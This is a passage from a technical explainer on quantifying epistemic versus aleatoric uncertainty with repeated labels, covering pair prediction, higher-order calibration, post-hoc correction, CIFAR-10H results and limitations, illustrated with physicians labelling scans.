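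Such a loss averages the penalties for all the label distributions in the output. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely possibilities for a scan, p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. If the penalty is the squared error and the label is "cast", an output that gives both possibilities equal weight has a loss of (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41. The loss is the same for "no cast". An output that puts all its weight on p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 for either label, so training favours it. The amount of data makes no difference. The loss is lowest for complete certainty that a coin's probability of heads is 0.7, whether the data are 14 heads in 20 tosses or 14,000 heads in 20,000.

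Many methods add a penalty for outputs that are too concentrated. This preserves some spread, but how much depends on the weight the researcher gives the penalty. Bengs and colleagues observe that most methods have such settings, which makes the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss on single labels that gives a learner an incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Suppose one person is sure that p, the probability of "cast", is 0.5, and another thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Both expect "cast" with probability one half, so under any loss on single labels, each output has the same expected loss for both of them, and the same output is best for both. Pairs of labels for the same input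 can distinguish them, because the first person expects the labels to differ in 50% of pairs and the second expects 18%.

### Predicting pairs

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of training on pairs of labels. An expert who knows how often each answer occurs gains nothing from seeing a colleague's answer first, but a student who doesn't know this can improve a guess by copying. Johnson and colleagues therefore train a network to predict two independent labels for each image and let it "cheat" by using one label to predict the other. The more the first label changes the network's prediction of the second, the less the network had learned about how often each label occurs for that image.

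For a label y, the epistemic variance is

p(y) × [p(y given that the other label is y) − p(y)].

In the group where 30% of pairs disagree, both labels are "cast" in 35% of pairs. Seeing one "cast" raises the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, as before. The probability stays at 0.5 in the ambiguous group, giving 0, and rises to 1 in the mixed group, giving 0.25. A physician who uses the network doesn't need a second opinion on the new scan for this calculation, because the network can compute its prediction as if somebody had already answered "cast".

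Johnson and colleagues call a predictor second-order calibrated if, in each group of inputs it cannot distinguish, its scores match the average true probabilities and its epistemic variances match how much those probabilities vary. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. Muralidharan and Najmi (2015) used the term earlier, in *Second Order Calibration*, for a method that, unlike pair prediction, required a known formula for the distribution of the outcomes.

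If a calibrated predictor gives an epistemic variance of V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the score for at least 95% of the inputs with that variance. With a score of 0.5 and V = 0.002, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. With V = 0.10, the distance is 1.41, so the range includes every probability from 0 to 1.

Pairs are useful even if the predictor is badly calibrated. Let s be the score for "cast", and let y be 1 for "cast" and 0 otherwise. With one label, the average squared error at a scan is

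average of (y − s)² = p(1 − p) + (p − s)²,

which mixes the noise in the label with the error in the score. With two independent labels,

average of (y₁ − s)(y₂ − s) = (p − s)²,

because the noise in one label is unrelated to the noise in the other and cancels out. Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct the variances on a separate set of paired labels. The resulting limits on p are valid without assumptions about the true label distribution, which, as Barber (2020) had proved, single labels cannot provide in any useful form.

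A similar calculation works for numerical outcomes. In the earlier example from Jiménez and colleagues, an ensemble would learn a variance of 0.26 instead of 0.01 because it counted its own errors as noise. Half the average squared difference between two readings at the same input would be 0.01, however wrong the ensemble was. Lahlou and colleagues (2021) had already used such differences to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

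The method extends to answers in words. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They divided the probability the model gave each statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as somebody else's answer. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is on average at most 1 minus this ratio. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the ratio was 0.29 for "That's the number six" and 0.53 for "That's an even number". The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. However, some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

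### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture for each input, which is a list of label distributions with weights. Let [x] be the group of all inputs that get the same mixture as x. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every x,

predicted mixture at x = mixture of the true distributions p*(y|x′) over the inputs x′ in [x].

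The mixture must put all its weight on a 50% probability of "cast" for the ambiguous group and split its weight equally between 0% and 100% for the mixed group. Ordinary calibration requires only that the averages match, so a score of 50% satisfies it in both groups.

The main theorem concerns the entropy decomposition. If the predictor is higher-order calibrated, then

average entropy in the predicted mixture = average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs in [x].

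The proof is that the two mixtures are identical, so any average has the same value under both. For the same reason, the epistemic estimate is the average gap between each input's true distribution and the group's average distribution. Under log loss, each input's gap is the regret E*(x) from predicting the group's average. A hospital still cannot compute the regret for a single scan, but it can estimate the average regret for a group.

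A program can be higher-order calibrated even if it cannot tell any two scans apart. For example, it could give every scan the same mixture, provided that the mixture matches the whole population. Unlike a constant classifier's infinite certified radius, the program's epistemic estimate would reveal the problem, because the estimate would be large whenever the true distributions differed between scans.

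Nobody observes p*(y|x) directly, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a version of higher-order calibration that uses k labels per input. For each input, k people independently choose a label, which gives each label a share of the votes. The predictor is kth-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs, every possible set of vote shares occurs as often as it predicts. With k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, with k = 2 it is the second-order calibration of Johnson and colleagues, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

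With two classes, k labels per input determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵏ. Variance depends only on p and p², so two labels per input are enough to divide it exactly into its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Entropy also depends on higher powers, so it can divide differently in two groups even if, in both, half of all labels are "cast" and 30% of pairs disagree.

| Scans in the group | Average variance within scans | Average entropy | Four physicians all agree |
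|---|---|---|---|
| Half with p = 0.18, half with p = 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.69 bits | 44.5% |
| 60% with p = 0.5, 20% with p = 0, 20% with p = 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 bits | 47.5% |

No number of pairs can distinguish these groups, but sets of four labels can. Ahdritz and colleagues recommend variance for most practical purposes because its values are similar to those of entropy when both are scaled to the same maximum.

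### Correction after training and the cost of more labels

A hospital can turn an ordinary network into a higher-order predictor without retraining it:

1. Sort the scans into groups with similar scores, such as 0.60 to 0.65.
2. Take a new set of scans and have k physicians label each one independently.
3. For each of these scans, record the share of physicians who chose each label.
4. For a future scan, find its group and output all the recorded shares from that group, with equal weights.

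When k, the number of labels per example, is small, the recorded shares are more extreme than the true ones. Two physicians can only produce a share of 0, 0.5 or 1. If 30% of pairs disagree, the average variance computed from these shares is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, half the correct value of 0.15. In general, the computed variance is (k − 1)/k times the correct value, on average, so multiplying by k/(k − 1) corrects it. Entropy is also underestimated, but is harder to correct.

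The alternative is to train the network on repeated labels from the start, treating every combination of k labels as its own class. If order is ignored, two classes give only k + 1 combinations, but ten classes give 55 for k = 2, 2,002 for k = 5 and 92,378 for k = 10.

The number of scans the proof requires for the correction also depends on the number of combinations. The error is the distance between the predicted mixture and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 2. For pairs with two classes, about 1,000 scans per group are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% certainty. About 8,200 are enough for pairs with ten classes, and about 278,000 for five labels with ten classes. Fewer may sometimes be enough. A hospital that wants only the variance can estimate the rate of disagreement to within five percentage points from about 740 pairs.

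More labels per scan also mean fewer scans for the same money. Ahdritz and colleagues leave the best balance as an open question.

### Results on images

Both teams used CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Ahdritz and colleagues sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and score, then used half of the images to correct an ordinary network and the other half to test it. The table shows the average gap between a group's estimated and true aleatoric uncertainty.

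| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, uncorrected | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| Corrected with 2 labels per image | 0.307 |
| Corrected with 5 labels per image | 0.158 |
| Corrected with 10 labels per image | 0.088 |
| Corrected with 50 labels per image | 0.026 |

The correction used 5,000 images, or about 50 per group, far fewer than the proof requires. With two labels per image it did no better than the ensemble, partly because pairs make the recorded shares too extreme. The figure for 50 labels overstates the correction's accuracy, because the "true" uncertainty also comes from about 50 labels per image. The scale of the figures is also puzzling, because Ahdritz and colleagues report an average true uncertainty of 0.17, and estimating zero for every image would therefore give an average gap of only 0.17. The figures are therefore safer for comparing methods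 than for judging any one method's accuracy.

A second test used about 36,000 photographs of faces, and ten people had chosen an emotion for each one. With four labels per image, the gap was 0.139 after correction and 0.355 after training on the combinations directly. Direct training raised accuracy from 80.2% to 81.9%, while the correction did not change it. The two methods may group the images differently, so the comparison is not exact.

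The estimates also seemed to sort CIFAR-10 images sensibly. Images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people recognised easily but that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles. Most of the images with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were of poor quality. One exception was a clear picture of a person holding a cat, which annotators had disagreed about how to label.

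Johnson and colleagues tested the epistemic estimates by comparing each method's average epistemic variance with the actual squared difference between its predictions and the annotators' label shares. They made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
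| Evidential method | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, better of two networks | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its estimate did not change. The pair predictor's estimate rose with its error, and the predictor matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original task. This is good evidence that repeated labels can reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share, at least on images like those used for training.

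### Labels from the same patient or from another

How missing features count also depends on where the second label comes from. In the earlier example of the missing blood test, suppose physicians who see both the image and the test result diagnose pneumonia at the same rates, 50% for a positive test and 5% for a negative one. The total variance of a diagnosis, given only the image, is then again 0.1204.

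If the second diagnosis concerns another patient with the same image, the two test results are unrelated. About 24.1% of the pairs then disagree. Half of that is 0.1204, the total variance, so all the variance counts as aleatoric. If a second physician instead judges the same patient, both diagnoses depend on the same test result. In that case 17.6% of the pairs disagree, and the aleatoric part is half of that, 0.088. The remaining 0.0324 comes from the missing test and counts as epistemic.

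The definitions relative to p*(y|x) require the second label to come from another patient with the same image. In practice two patients almost never have identical scans, so the second label comes from the same patient. With repeated labels, uncertainty due to features missing from the image, such as the blood test, then usually counts as epistemic, provided that the labelling physicians know about those features. If the physicians see only the scan, the blood test cannot influence their labels.

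Whether uncertainty is classed as aleatoric or epistemic can have practical consequences. Johnson and colleagues trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with an unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model was shown its location only half of the time. Both demonstrations in each training pair had the patch in the same place, so uncertainty about its location counted as epistemic. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept to those around it. If the two demonstrations had come from lakes with different unsafe patches, one would have carried no information about the other. The uncertainty would then have counted as aleatoric, and the method would have had no basis for rejecting the dangerous routes.

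### Limits of repeated labels

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers. Recording the same outcome twice would not help, because the two records would always agree and all the uncertainty would look epistemic.

A hospital can collect several opinions instead, but these measure how much physicians disagree, not how often they are right. In the mining town, physicians who trained in the city might all read the shadow as pneumonia. Their labels would agree, so both kinds of uncertainty would appear close to zero, although 90% of the diagnoses would be wrong.

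The labels must also be independent. Suppose every scan in a group is ambiguous, but the second physician copies the first one's answer 40% of the time. Disagreement falls from 50% to 30%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that 0.10 of the variance is epistemic. Shared training can have the same effect. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models similar experts as subject to the same random influences, so that one expert's answer helps predict another's. In the earlier study of occupation codes, two experts from the same institute agreed much more often than experts from different institutes. A hospital that takes both opinions from one department may therefore underestimate how ambiguous its scans are.

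Even with independent labels, the guarantee holds only on average over a group. In the second row of the table with two groups, 60% of the scans are evenly split and 40% are clear-cut, but all of them get the same aleatoric estimate of 0.60 bits, which is wrong for every scan. A network that distinguished the clear-cut scans would group them separately and estimate 0 bits for them and 1 bit for the rest.

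The guarantee also holds only for groups with the same composition as the labelled data. Suppose that 95% of physicians in the city would diagnose pneumonia from any scan with the shadow, and that the network has learned this. The epistemic estimate is zero, and it stays zero when the network is used in the mining town, even if only 10% of the physicians there would make the same diagnosis. Pairs of labels from the mining town would show that the network is wrong there, since the average product of the two errors would be (0.10 − 0.95)², or about 0.72.
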